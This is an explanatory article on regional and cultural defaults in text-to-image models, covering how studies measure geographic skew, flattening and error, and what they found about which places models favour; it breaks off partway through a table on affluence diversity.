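# Regional and Cultural Defaults in Text-to-Image Models: When Does a Skew Count as a Harm?

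## What is a regional or cultural default in an image generator?

A text-to-image model is a program that produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Prompts are short, so the model supplies most of the detail in the image. A regional default is the place whose look the model uses disproportionately often when the prompt names no place. A cultural default is the equivalent for customs, dress, food or objects. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), for example, prompts for weddings, holidays and funerals produced mostly Western settings, and some produced only Western settings.

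### From prompt to picture

Developers start by collecting pictures and their accompanying text from the web. LAION-5B, a widely used open collection, holds 5.85 billion such pairs. *DrawL* (2024) notes that developers who need this much data commonly rely on web collections that are uncurated or filtered only by automatic tools. The model learns from the pairs which visual features tend to go with which words.

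Most current models generate pictures by one of two methods, diffusion or autoregression. In diffusion, developers add random noise to real pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, using the prompt to guide each step. In flow matching, a closely related method, the network learns to predict the motion along a straight path from noise to picture (Feng et al., 2026, *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents*). Autoregressive models treat a picture as a series of tokens, or small coded pieces, and generate these with the same network that generates text. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) describes hybrid models as autoregressive for text and diffusion-based for images.

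The choice of method probably matters less for defaults than the randomness all the methods share. The same prompt with a different random start gives a different picture, so a default is a property of many images, and a single American-looking kitchen is no evidence of one. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore rendered every prompt in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a test of stereotyped defaults, from three random starts.

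Most users work with a deployed system, which includes the model and everything else between their prompt and the image they see. In many commercial products, a language model rewrites the prompt first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode that adds reasoning and live web search before the system generates an image, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes safeguards around the newer model. A skew in the final image could come from any of these parts.

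### What the prompt leaves open

Any scene description of reasonable length omits most of what a viewer would see. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives the example of "a man counting money in a car". Banknotes, licence plates and the side of the steering wheel differ between countries, and the sentence specifies none of them. A photorealistic picture usually has to show a particular version of whatever is in view, such as a steering wheel on the left or on the right.

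Hutchinson and colleagues see two ways to handle a vague prompt. The system can keep the picture equally vague, with a blurred background, a figure facing away or a stick drawing, or it can return a set of images that spans the possible readings. Vague pictures seem to be rare in practice. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, asked three systems for portraits of people with traits such as "friendly" or "powerful". No more than 11% of any system's images lacked a cue to gender, to skin colour or to age, though the prompts asked for colour photographs, which discouraged vagueness. When the picture isn't vague, the model has to "fill in the blanks", in their phrase, from its training data.

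A model can follow prompts closely and still have a strong default, because a default affects what the prompt leaves out. When Dai and colleagues ran their neutral prompts through OpenAI's GPT Image 2, the images matched the prompt 99.6% of the time but averaged 3.49 on a stereotype scale from 0 to 5, the highest score of the four models tested. The prompts came from scenes that had already produced stereotypes on another model, so the score is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

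Given the prompt "a kitchen", the model has to choose the size of the room, the kind of stove, the floor and what is on the counter. Even a wall socket can indicate a region. Two flat slots above a round hole suggest North America, while three rectangular slots suggest Britain or Nigeria. If most of the kitchens in the training data are American, most of the output will look American too, even though the user didn't ask for an American kitchen.

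Changing the prompt to "a kitchen in Lagos" shifts the odds toward the kinds of images captioned "Lagos", or perhaps just "Nigeria" or "Africa", in the training data. Lagos has fitted kitchens in new flats and shared kitchens in crowded tenements, and a user who runs the prompt twenty times might reasonably hope to see both.

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) used nearly this pair of prompts in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*. They gave two models ten nouns, including "kitchen", each with and without a country name. Residents of 27 countries then rated how closely the images resembled their surroundings. Nigeria is not among the 27 because only two people there responded to the survey.

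### Three problems that often share one name

Writers on "geographic bias" in image generators may mean any of the following:

- A default, which shows in the response to "a kitchen". The rooms look American far more often than they should on some stated expectation.
- Flattening, which shows in the response to "a kitchen in Lagos". The model reduces the place to a few features and repeats them whatever the subject. If those features are a widely held generalisation about the place or its people, the flattening is also stereotyping.
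- Plain error, where the model draws a named object wrongly. The prompt asks for jollof rice on the stove and the picture shows a soup.

A model can have a narrow default and still depict other places well when the prompt names them. For example, it might produce an American room every time for "a kitchen" but a varied, accurate range of kitchens for "a kitchen in Lagos". *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two open models, which drew specific named places with recognisable regional differences but produced narrow national stereotypes when the prompt was broader.

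A model can also have no default and still show little variety within each country. If a developer made "a kitchen" cycle evenly through the world's countries, each country's kitchens could still be copies of one another. *GeoDiv* (2026) found that in most of the image sets it examined, the ground was always dirt or gravel in pictures of Nigeria and always grass in pictures of the United States, so even the country that models favour can be shown with little variety. Removing the default from such a model would mean that more people saw Nigeria with only dirt or gravel.

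Flattening can also happen when no single image is wrong. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) compared generated images of named countries with real ones. It measured precision, which is roughly the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall, which is the share of the real variety that the generated images cover. Recall was close to zero, but precision was moderate to high, so someone checking the images one at a time would find little to object to.

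American food is the best example of error on its own. Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024), in *The World Wide Recipe*, asked people from six countries to review generated images of their own dishes. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got only 42% of the American dishes right, even though the United States is a usual default and the American reviewers saw no national stereotype in the results. For Nigerian dishes the figure was 4%. The American images also help distinguish flattening from stereotyping. Nearly all of them showed the dish on finished wood of some kind, but no American reviewer flagged this repeated feature as a stereotype. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, likewise treat a narrow depiction as necessary but not sufficient for stereotyping.

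The three are distinct but related, since a strong default can override an explicit request. Dai and colleagues found that in scenes where the model Qwen-Image always drew the stereotype unprompted, it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite. When asked for a woman mover, it drew a man in every sample. It is less certain whether place names behave the same way, since most of the usable scenes concerned profession, race or gender, and the nationality scenes were left out because nationality was too hard to judge from an image.

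### Defaults inside defaults

The term "regional default" comes from Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Regional Defaults from Photorealistic Forests in Text-to-Image Generation with DALL·E 2*. They define it as the tendency of text-to-image models to depict certain regions disproportionately, to the exclusion of others. They looked for it in one model, DALL·E 2, by requesting images of forests at several geographic scales.

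Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, showed generated images to focus groups from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, so the West was the default for the world. "South Asian family" produced clothes that Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants recognised as Indian, so India was the default for South Asia. Prompts that named India produced what participants identified as upper-caste, North Indian subjects. The researchers stress that, with four images per prompt, they observed these defaults but did not measure how often they occur. Later work took its main idea from this study. Liu and colleagues asked whether, if the West is the default for the world, the United States is the default when the unit is the country.

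Defaults can be nested, which complicates the distinction between a default and flattening. "A kitchen in Nigeria" names a country but leaves the city, income and decade open, so the model supplies those too. What looks like flattening at the level of the country is therefore a default at the level of those details. Later usage reflects this overlap. *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation* (Liu, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses "defaults" for prototypical places in general, and one of its examples is a system that keeps drawing St Stephen's Cathedral when the prompt asks for Vienna. The two terms are still worth separating because a user who typed "a kitchen" can add a place name and try again, while one who typed "a kitchen in Lagos" has already done that.

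### The group that needs no label

The linguistic concept of markedness helps explain why a default is hard to notice for people who share it. The English plural "kitchens" is marked because it has an ending, while the singular "kitchen" is unmarked. *Marked Personas* (2023) applies the idea to social groups. People treat a dominant group as the standard case and mention it without explanation, but they label other groups. Wording that seems neutral can therefore favour the dominant group. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites experiments in which masculine forms made listeners think of men even after they were told to treat the forms as generic.

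Models pick up the pattern. CLIP is a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. According to *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), CLIP tends to prefer "a photo of a person" to "a photo of a white person" when the face is white. For Black and Asian faces, it tends to prefer the caption that names the race.

In pictures, the mark is a visible sign of difference. Magomere and colleagues found that dishes from Cameroon, Nigeria and South Africa tended to be shown in crockery with generic "African" patterns, while images of American dishes included nothing to signal America. Comparing prompts shows the same asymmetry. Across five open models, *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that images for prompts with no country closely resembled those for prompts that named the United States. Naming the country presumably changed little because the images were already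 American.

Urman and colleagues measure this in the text of rewritten prompts. They take the rewritten versions of "a living room" and of the same prompt with a country named, convert each into a vector that represents its meaning, and subtract the cosine similarity of the two vectors from one. A score of zero means that naming the country made no difference. They call the score descriptive, not normative, which seems right because a living room in Senegal ought to differ from one in Italy, so a high score is not a fault in itself. The low scores are the informative ones, because they show which countries' prompts are closest to the prompt that names no country.

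### Why studies count countries

Most of these studies examine culture but use the country as their unit of analysis, largely for practical reasons. A country name fits into a prompt template, crowdsourcing platforms recruit by country, and population figures are reported by country. Urman and colleagues go a little further and pair languages with places, so Spanish appears once with Mexico and once with Spain.

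Using countries to stand in for cultures hides differences within borders, such as the caste and regional hierarchy that Indian participants described to Qadri and colleagues. It also splits cultures that cross borders, as in Punjab, which lies partly in India and partly in Pakistan. Geographers call the general form of this problem the modifiable areal unit problem, which Liu and colleagues discuss. The same observations can support different conclusions when an analyst changes the size of the units or redraws their boundaries. For example, a model could look balanced between continents but badly skewed between countries.

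The survey by Basu and colleagues gives a rough sense of how much disagreement a country average can hide. For each country, they computed the share of participants who chose the most popular of five ratings. Agreement was highest for flags, at 81%, and lowest for kitchens, at 41%. Random answers would give about 20%. Some of the gap may be noise, but it may also arise because people in a country share a flag but have different kitchens, and so disagree about whether a kitchen looks like theirs.

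A dataset's categories can also be finer for some countries than for others. Magomere and colleagues found that an existing food dataset had ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", which it assigned to many countries. Nigerian contributors had submitted three distinct pottages. A test built on that dataset could not detect when a model confused the three.

### From a skew to a harm

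In Basu and colleagues' survey, participants in Japan gave images generated without a country name in the prompt an average of 1.95 out of 5 for resemblance to their surroundings, which is good evidence that the images did not look like Japan. Basu and colleagues also suggest, though they did not measure this, that systems that produce such images would probably be unpleasant to use for people in underrepresented places and could distort the datasets that developers build from generated images.

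Most of the evidence on defaults measures skew in a model's outputs. Someone counts images and compares the count with a reference distribution, which is the mix of places they think the outputs should show. Calling the skew a harm adds the claim that somebody is worse off, in some way and to some degree. The same picture of an American kitchen might make a designer in Osaka spend a minute retyping the prompt, strike a viewer in Lagos as one more picture of a world without Nigerians, and go unnoticed by a third person. The count is the same in all three cases, so connecting it to a harm takes something more than the count.

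## How are defaults measured, and which places do models favour?

Image files don't state which country a picture shows, so researchers measuring defaults have to identify the place in other ways. They have asked residents whether the images look like home, compared images with one another by computer, and labelled the places by hand and counted them. Most of this work starts with an unnamed-place prompt, which names no country, region or culture. The results mostly suggest that models favour the United States, though each method has gaps that limit what it can show about other places.

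### Asking residents

Basu and colleagues had 540 people in 27 countries rate images from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, two leading models at the time. The images were based on ten nouns: city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen. They chose these from the most frequent nouns in a large set of web captions, after removing things that look the same everywhere, such as the sky.

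Each participant saw 80 images. Half came from prompts that named no place ("high definition image of a house") and half from prompts that named the participant's own country ("high definition image of a typical house in Japan"). Participants rated how well each image reflected the houses, roads and so on around them, from 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "to a great extent". Four trick questions, such as one that asked about apples but showed mangoes, identified participants who weren't paying attention.

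| Raters' country | No place named | Own country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.23 | 3.74 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 |

When prompts didn't name a country, 25 of the 27 countries scored below 3. Naming the country raised the score for every country. DALL·E 2 gained 1.44 points on average, about twice Stable Diffusion's gain of 0.75. The United States gained least, at 0.19, roughly as expected if the images from unnamed prompts were already American. The prompts that named a country also contained the word "typical", so some of the gain may come from that word.

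The scores rose with a country's population (a correlation of 0.64) and had no relation to its income per person (−0.03). Both figures are weak evidence, because the sample is small and lopsided.

Most of the 27 countries are fairly rich, South Africa is the only African one, and China is missing, so the survey hardly tests whether models neglect poor countries. Basu and colleagues think that including more participants from developing countries might change the result. The United States and India probably account for much of the correlation with population, because they are by far the largest countries in the sample and have the two highest scores.

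Surprisingly, India scored highest when DALL·E 2 is considered alone, with 3.44 against 3.24 for the United States. Perhaps the model drew some Indian-looking scenes. Each country's unnamed score is based on only 40 images, so changing one image's rating from 1 to 5 adds 0.1 to the average. Raters' habits may also matter. Indian participants reported the strongest influence of photorealism on their ratings, at 4.16 out of 5, and this kind of survey can't separate the effect of familiar images from that of generous raters.

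Ratings also don't assign each image to a single place. DALL·E 2's houses averaged 3.95 among participants in the United States and Canada and 2.09 among everyone else. Canada may rank third overall only because its houses look like American ones. A high score therefore means that residents recognise the images, but not necessarily that the model drew their country.

Surveys are slow and expensive, so Basu and colleagues tried to replace the participants with CLIP, the caption-matching model. They tested whether CLIP scored the image that residents had found more representative higher than the other image in a pair. It did so 52.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They also tried to predict each image's rating from the most similar image already rated, but this was less accurate than guessing 3 for every image.

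### Comparing images with images

Another approach is to generate an image for each place by name and see which one most resembles the image generated without a place name. Liu and colleagues did this for forests. They asked DALL·E 2 for "forest", then for a forest in each UN region, sub-region and country, and got 275 images, one for each place. OpenAI's safety system blocked five requests, including those for Sudan and Eritrea.

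The researchers converted the images to greyscale and compared them in two ways. Mean squared error averages the squared differences in brightness between pixels at the same position in two images. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and structure within small windows, which is closer to how people see. The regional default at each level is the place whose image is closest to the one for the plain prompt "forest".

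| Level | Nearest by squared error | Nearest by structural similarity | Most forest in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Americas | Europe | Americas |
| Sub-region | Latin America and the Caribbean | Latin America and the Caribbean | Eastern Europe |
| Intermediate region | South America | Southern Africa | South America |
| Country or territory | Nauru | Uganda | Russia |

The measures agree at only one of the four levels. At the country level they disagree about as much as possible. Nauru is in Oceania, which structural similarity ranks the least similar region, and Uganda is in Africa, which squared error ranks last. Nauru also has no forest, according to the UN statistics that Liu and colleagues used.

 

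These results do not show that DALL·E 2 favours Nauru, because the study used only one image per place and a different random start could have put another place first. Squared error also depends heavily on composition, since two photographs of the same wood taken a few steps apart will differ at almost every pixel. The study's lasting contribution is its design, which showed that the place a model appears to favour can change with the size of the region.

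*Exposing Blindspots* makes the same kind of comparison with many more images and a better measure of similarity. It covers five open models, including some built in China, such as Qwen-Image. The prompts cover 36 subjects, such as houses, snacks, and brides and grooms, and name either one of six countries (China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States) or no country. Each subject has a "traditional", a "modern" and a plain version.

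The researchers used CLIP to convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They reduced each embedding to two numbers and sorted the images into clusters. They then calculated the share of each country's images in each cluster and compared those shares between countries. The resulting proximity score is 1 when two sets of images have the same shares in every cluster.

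The closest pair was the United States and "no country", at 0.892 on average, with almost no variation between the models. China and Korea came next at 0.888, then Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the three pairs means little. In these images, "no country" is about as close to the United States as China is to Korea.

The United States is the only one of the six countries outside Asia and Africa, so a broadly Western default, or even a Canadian one, would have produced much the same result. The reduction to two numbers also loses most of the detail in each image.

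The models defaulted to a period as well as a place. The researchers scored each image by whether it was closer to the "traditional" or the "modern" versions of its subject. In all five models, images leaned modern when the prompt named the United States or no country. Houses, landmarks and religious rituals leaned traditional for most countries, but often leaned modern in these two cases.

### When the automatic score misses the damage

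The same study tested whether editing could make an image more representative of a named country. The researchers gave each editing model a starting image, instructed it to change the image to represent a subject in that country, and repeated this for five rounds. Seventeen raters, three from each country except India, which had two, judged only images of their own country. They scored image quality and cultural representation from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

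CLIPScore, a standard automatic measure of how well an image fits its prompt, rose by only 0.7% on average, but the raters' scores mostly fell sharply. For the HiDream editor's images of Nigeria, CLIPScore rose by 2.2% while the human score fell by 69.5%, to 1.23. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was the exception, with raters' scores falling by about 3% on average.

This is good evidence that CLIPScore can miss damage that people see at once, but weaker evidence that editing erodes culture in particular. Images of the United States deteriorated about as much as images of Nigeria, and the human score mixes culture with picture quality. An automatic measure of visual appeal, which has no information about culture, tracked the human score fairly closely (correlation of 0.78, against 0.42 for CLIPScore). Much of the fall may come from pictures getting uglier with each edit.

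The study also built a measure in which a language model writes yes-or-no questions from Wikipedia text and a vision model answers them about the image. Scores on this measure fell along with the human scores. Its reported agreement with raters was 73.8% on the best of four images and 83.7% on the worst. For unedited images, however, agreement on the best image ranged from about 25%, which is chance with four options, to 77%.

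Two smaller tests used different edits. In one, the models started from a green mannequin on a white background and added a setting, text in the local script, food, clothes and accessories. Quality declined as more was added, and the text was often gibberish. In the other, the models had to transform a picture into the style of a given country. Pictures for other countries often turned into drawings or paintings, while American ones stayed photographic. This last result comes from looking at the images rather than counting them, but it fits the idea that the models treat American surroundings as ordinary reality and other countries' surroundings as a style.

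### Counting effective places

The simplest measure of a default is the share of images labelled with each place. A person or a classifier trained on images of named places can assign the labels. A classifier must assign every image to one of the places it was trained on, so it may label even a blank wall with a country.

Shares are awkward to compare when there are many places, so geographers have borrowed a summary from ecology. The Hill number gives the effective number of different places in a set of images: how many equally common places would be just as diverse. If *p* is the share of images that show a given place, the formula is

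D = (sum of *p*^*q* over all places)^(1/(1−*q*))

The order, *q*, sets how much weight common places get. Liu and colleagues describe the three usual choices in their review of geographic bias:

- At order 0, the Hill number is the number of places that appear at all. A place with one image counts as much as a place with seventy.
- At order 1, the formula above would divide by zero, so its limit takes over: *e* raised to the power of the Shannon entropy, which is minus the sum of *p* ln *p*. Each place counts in proportion to its share.
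- At order 2, it is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, which gives common places the most weight.

Suppose a model produces 100 kitchens, of which 70 look American and 10 each look Canadian, Nigerian and Japanese. At order 0, there are 4 places. At order 1, the entropy is about 0.94, and *e*^0.94 is about 2.56. At order 2, the squared shares add up to 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, and 1/0.52 is about 1.92. The kitchens represent four countries, but at order 2 they are about as varied as an even split between two.

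The Hill number treats every pair of places as completely different, though an American kitchen and a Canadian one may be hard to tell apart. The Leinster–Cobbold number corrects for this. It needs a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of places. For each place, it works out how ordinary that place is within the set, by adding up the shares of all places weighted by their similarity to it. It then uses that figure where the Hill number would use the place's own share:

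D = (sum of *p* × *ordinariness*^(*q*−1) over all places)^(1/(1−*q*))

If American and Canadian kitchens have a similarity of 0.8 and all other pairs have 0, the ordinariness of an American kitchen is 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.78, and that of a Canadian kitchen is 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.66. Nigerian and Japanese kitchens stay at 0.10.

| 100 kitchens | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, 25 each | 4 | 4 | 4 |
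| 70/10/10/10, Hill number | 4 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| 70/10/10/10, with similarity | 3.05 | 1.97 | 1.58 |

### Thirty pictures of Vienna

Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, calculated both numbers for a single prompt, "Generate an image of Vienna." Because the prompt names a city, the study measures variety within that city rather than a global default, but the calculation is the same.

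The researchers ran the prompt in 30 separate sessions for each of six OpenAI models. Five were image models: DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3, GPT Image 1, GPT Image 1 Mini and GPT Image 1.5. The sixth was GPT-4o, a language model that rewrites the prompt and passes it to an image model. They labelled each picture by the landmark in the foreground, and each rewritten prompt by the first landmark it mentioned.

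St Stephen's Cathedral dominated the pictures of Vienna throughout. GPT Image 1 put it in the foreground of 29 of its 30 pictures (97%) and drew another church, the Karlskirche, in the remaining one. The Hill number, or effective number of landmarks, is therefore 2 at order 0 but close to 1 at orders 1 and 2 (about 1.16 and 1.07).

For the similarity-sensitive version, the researchers used Wikidata, an open database that links things to the categories they belong to. They calculated the similarity of two landmarks by counting the links on the shortest path between them, adding one, and dividing one by the result. St Stephen's is three links from the Karlskirche, which gives a similarity of 0.25, and four links from the State Opera, which gives 0.20.

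GPT Image 1 was the least diverse model at every order, both by Hill number and by the measure that also accounts for similarity. Whether newer models are generally less diverse depends on the measure. DALL·E 2, the oldest, had the highest Hill number above roughly order 1, but this result is hard to interpret because the researchers could identify no landmark in a third of its pictures. When similarity was included, GPT Image 1.5, the newest, scored highest above roughly order 1.5. For both DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o, the rewritten prompts were more varied than the pictures.

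Liu and colleagues also take the lower scores on the similarity-sensitive measure as evidence that the models are less diverse than the Hill number suggests. That inference is shaky because the size of the drop depends partly on how the researchers turned links into similarities. Any similarity above zero lowers the score, and here no pair of landmarks had a similarity below 0.20. Even six landmarks in equal shares, each 0.20 similar to the rest, would score only 3.

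### What a diversity number leaves out

A Hill number can show that a default is strong, but not which country it favours. If 70 of the 100 kitchens looked Nigerian and 10 looked American, the results would still be 4, 2.56 and 1.92. Two models with identical scores could therefore favour different countries, so readers also need to see each country's share.

The Hill number also has no reference distribution, and Liu and colleagues' review describes bias as a systematic deviation from one. An even split between countries maximises the Hill number, but it would show as many kitchens from Nauru as from India, and few people would call that the obvious target. No diversity measure can determine which mix would be fair.

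Sample size matters most at order 0. A place that makes up 1% of a model's output has only about a 26% chance of appearing in 30 images, so a study with more images tends to find more places even if the model is the same. Scores also depend on whether places are grouped by country or continent. The 70/10/10/10 split contains four countries but only three continents, and regrouping it by continent lowers the order-2 score from 1.92 to about 1.52.

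Finally, the number depends on the labels being correct and doesn't measure how well the model draws each place. Ten images labelled as Nigerian kitchens count as ten whether they are varied and accurate or all show the same mud hut. *GeoDiv* addresses this by measuring how varied the images of a named country are.

### Do newer and Chinese models differ?

The evidence on Chinese models suggests that a developer's location doesn't determine the default. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, compared four open models from Western groups with four from Chinese groups. They generated 1,000 faces with each model from a prompt for a photorealistic portrait of a person, and thousands more with an emotion added to the prompt. Most of the models over-represented White faces relative to the world's population, and the Western and Chinese models had broadly similar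 skews. The Chinese models showed the same patterns when prompted in Chinese.

Faces are only a rough guide to places, however. A White face could belong to someone in Ohio, Warsaw or Buenos Aires. The classifier also confused Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces so often that Wei and colleagues merged them into one category, which means the results cannot show how often each group appears.

Some of the evidence on commercial systems comes from the prompts they rewrite before generating an image. Urman and colleagues found that, in three such systems, naming the United States changed the meaning of the rewritten prompts least (distances of 0.21 to 0.31), followed by naming the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). This fits an English-speaking default, at least in the rewriting step.

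In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested more recent systems, including FLUX.2, HiDream-O1 and Ideogram 4.0, but measured values rather than places. They wrote prompts that leave a value open, such as a teacher and students communicating in a classroom. The picture might show a teacher lecturing to raised hands, or one leaning in to listen to a student. Vision-language models then judged which side of each of six cultural dimensions the picture supported. The score for a dimension is the number of images that support only one side minus the number that support only the other, divided by the number that support at least one side.

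All six systems leaned the same way on all six dimensions. For example, they favoured equality over hierarchy and individual autonomy over duty to the group. Changing the prompt from English to Chinese didn't change the direction of any preference, and setting the scene in China mostly changed how strong the preferences were. On a subset, the automated judgments matched those of human reviewers about 83% of the time. These shared preferences don't identify a particular country, because people in many countries hold these values.

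Dai and colleagues tested newer commercial models, including GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, but they scored stereotypes rather than places. For a prompt about a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom, all four models they tested drew a white couple. They also ran into two problems that would make it hard to count places in such systems. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of requests, mostly ones about race, religion or profession, so any count would cover only the requests that produced an image. And in the nationality scenes, which they tested on Qwen-Image, one automated judge could not match 86% of the neutral images to either of the nationalities offered, and the other could not match 93%.

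## How do models depict a place when the prompt names it?

Naming the country raised residents' ratings of the images in all 27 countries that Basu and colleagues surveyed. But ratings of single images don't measure variety, since near-copies of one recognisable kitchen would all score well. Studies of prompts that name a place therefore look at how much of a country's range the model draws. They mostly find a narrow range, and for some countries a poor one, though the size of the problem depends on the researchers' point of comparison.

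### Adding a place can shrink the range

In *DIG In*, an early automatic test, Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) gave five models prompts for an object alone ("car"), the object in a world region ("car in Africa") and the object in a country. They then compared the images with GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects taken by residents of six regions.

Software converts each image into an embedding and draws a boundary around every real photograph that extends to one of its nearest real neighbours. Realism, a form of precision, is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one boundary. Coverage, which replaces recall, is the share of real photographs whose boundary contains at least one generated image.

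Naming the region lowered both scores for four of the five models. The cars "in Africa" were nearly all boxy SUVs in rural or desert settings, which are rare in the real photographs. Naming a country instead of a region restored some coverage for most models. Part of that gain may come from the study design, because each region's images then came from prompts about three countries instead of a single prompt, which would normally give more variety.

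Models also sometimes left out the object when the prompt named a place. Some prompts for a bag in a named region produced an outdoor scene with no bag, and some for a bag in a named country produced its flag. Hall and colleagues suggest that captions with place names may come largely from travel sites and stock photography. That would fit with markedness, which they also raise, because people seldom mention where an ordinary car is.

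The scores depend heavily on which real photographs the generated images are compared with. When Hall and colleagues replaced GeoDE with DollarStreet, whose photographers sought out poor and remote places, naming the region improved the scores for Africa. The models' stereotyped scenes had more in common with those photographs. A low coverage score therefore means that the generated images miss part of a particular collection, which may or may not resemble the region.

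### How *GeoDiv* scores a country's images

*GeoDiv*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, doesn't need reference photographs. The researchers generated 160,000 images from prompts such as "a photo of a car in Nigeria", using four open models from 2024 or earlier (Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 Medium and 3.5, and FLUX.1-dev). They made 250 images for each combination of model, country and object, covering 16 countries and ten objects (backyard, bag, car, chair, cooking pot, dog, house, plate of food, storefront and stove). Commercial products often use a language model to rewrite prompts, but this study did not.

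The scoring has four steps:

1. Five language models propose questions about each object, such as whether a house has a flat or a sloped roof, and another model merges their lists. A fixed set of questions covers backgrounds, such as the type of road.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that accepts images as well as text, checks that the feature is visible and then picks one or more answers. It can also pick "none of the above", which it did 2.6% of the time.
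3. Gemini rates the whole image for affluence, from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury), and the object for maintenance, from 1 (severely damaged) to 5 (excellent).
4. The researchers convert each set of answers or ratings into a diversity score.

The score is a Hill number of order 1, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If *D* is the Hill number and *n* is the number of possible answers, the score is

(*D* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

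The score is 0 when every image gets the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common. If 90 of 100 houses have flat roofs and 10 have sloped ones, *D* is about 1.38 and the score is about 0.38.

To check Gemini's answers, the researchers put 240 of the questions to three crowd workers each. Gemini matched the majority answer 86% of the time. For the wealth ratings, three people in each of 14 countries rated 40 images of their own country. Gemini's rank correlation with their ratings averaged 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance, where 1 means an identical ranking.

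These are fairly good results, but nobody in Nigeria or Turkey took part, so the Nigerian ratings depend on Gemini alone. The check also can't show that the scale means the same thing everywhere. Gemini may rank Indian houses much as Indians do and still rate an Indian house more harshly than a similar Japanese one.

Repeating the whole procedure on the same images barely changed the scores. Changing "in" to "located in" in the prompt did affect one model, FLUX.1, whose new diversity scores had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the old ones.

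### Poor countries, rich countries and little variety in either

Images of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31 for affluence, while those of Japan, the UAE and the UK averaged 3.53. For maintenance, the averages were 3.34 and 4.30.

Many features varied with the country named in the prompt. Among car images, 77% of those for Nigeria showed dirt or gravel roads, while 85% of those for the United States showed paved roads. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew only single-burner stoves for India, Nigeria and Egypt and only multiple-burner stoves for the UK and the United States. It also drew 99% of Egyptian houses as stone buildings.

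Variety was also low for rich countries. India had the lowest overall diversity score, at 0.34, but Japan, the UK and the United States came next, at 0.36 or 0.37. Egypt had the highest, at only 0.41. The models seem to show similarly little variety within each of these countries, while depicting them at different levels of wealth.

| Images | Variety of objects | Variety of backgrounds | Overall diversity |
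|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Real photographs (GeoDE) | 0.60 | 0.42 | not given |

Stable Diffusion 2.1, the oldest of the models, produced the most varied images. FLUX.1 produced the most polished, averaging 3.82 for affluence and 4.73 for maintenance, compared with 2.41 and 3.23 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. FLUX.1 tended to draw a large house with a porch and a neat lawn whether the prompt named Nigeria, India, the UK or the United States. Its Nigerian houses averaged 4.15 for affluence and those from Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged 1.74, so neither model would be much help to someone who wanted a picture of an ordinary middle-income house in Nigeria.

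The real photographs were more varied than the generated images, in both objects and backgrounds. The comparison is imperfect because the GeoDE photographs covered only 14 of the 16 countries, leaving out India and the United States. More variety also doesn't always mean more accuracy. For cars in Indonesia, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.85 for variety, compared with 0.49 for the real photographs. The real cars were mostly ordinary mid-range vehicles, while the model's included many vintage and decaying ones.

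The real photographs also contained fewer signs of nationality. Gemini rated images from 1 ("highly globalized") to 5 ("deeply rooted in culture"), and *GeoDiv* reports averages for the countries where these ratings agreed best with residents' own. The real photographs, from GeoDE, averaged 1.87, and Stable Diffusion 2.1's images averaged 3.28. Gemini agreed with residents less on this scale than on the others, but the result makes sense because the prompt "a chair in Mexico" names the country, while someone photographing a chair at home in Mexico has no reason to make the picture look Mexican.

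### Should every country appear at every level of wealth?

*GeoDiv* considers whether an ideal set of images would show affluent, well-kept surroundings everywhere or the full range of economic conditions. It chooses the full range because that includes more people, and it also reports the average rating. To test that choice, suppose a country's real houses fall into the five levels of affluence in the proportions 10, 30, 40, 15 and 5, and a model generates 100 images of houses there.

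| Set of 100 houses | Houses at levels 1 to 5 | Average affluence | Diversity score |
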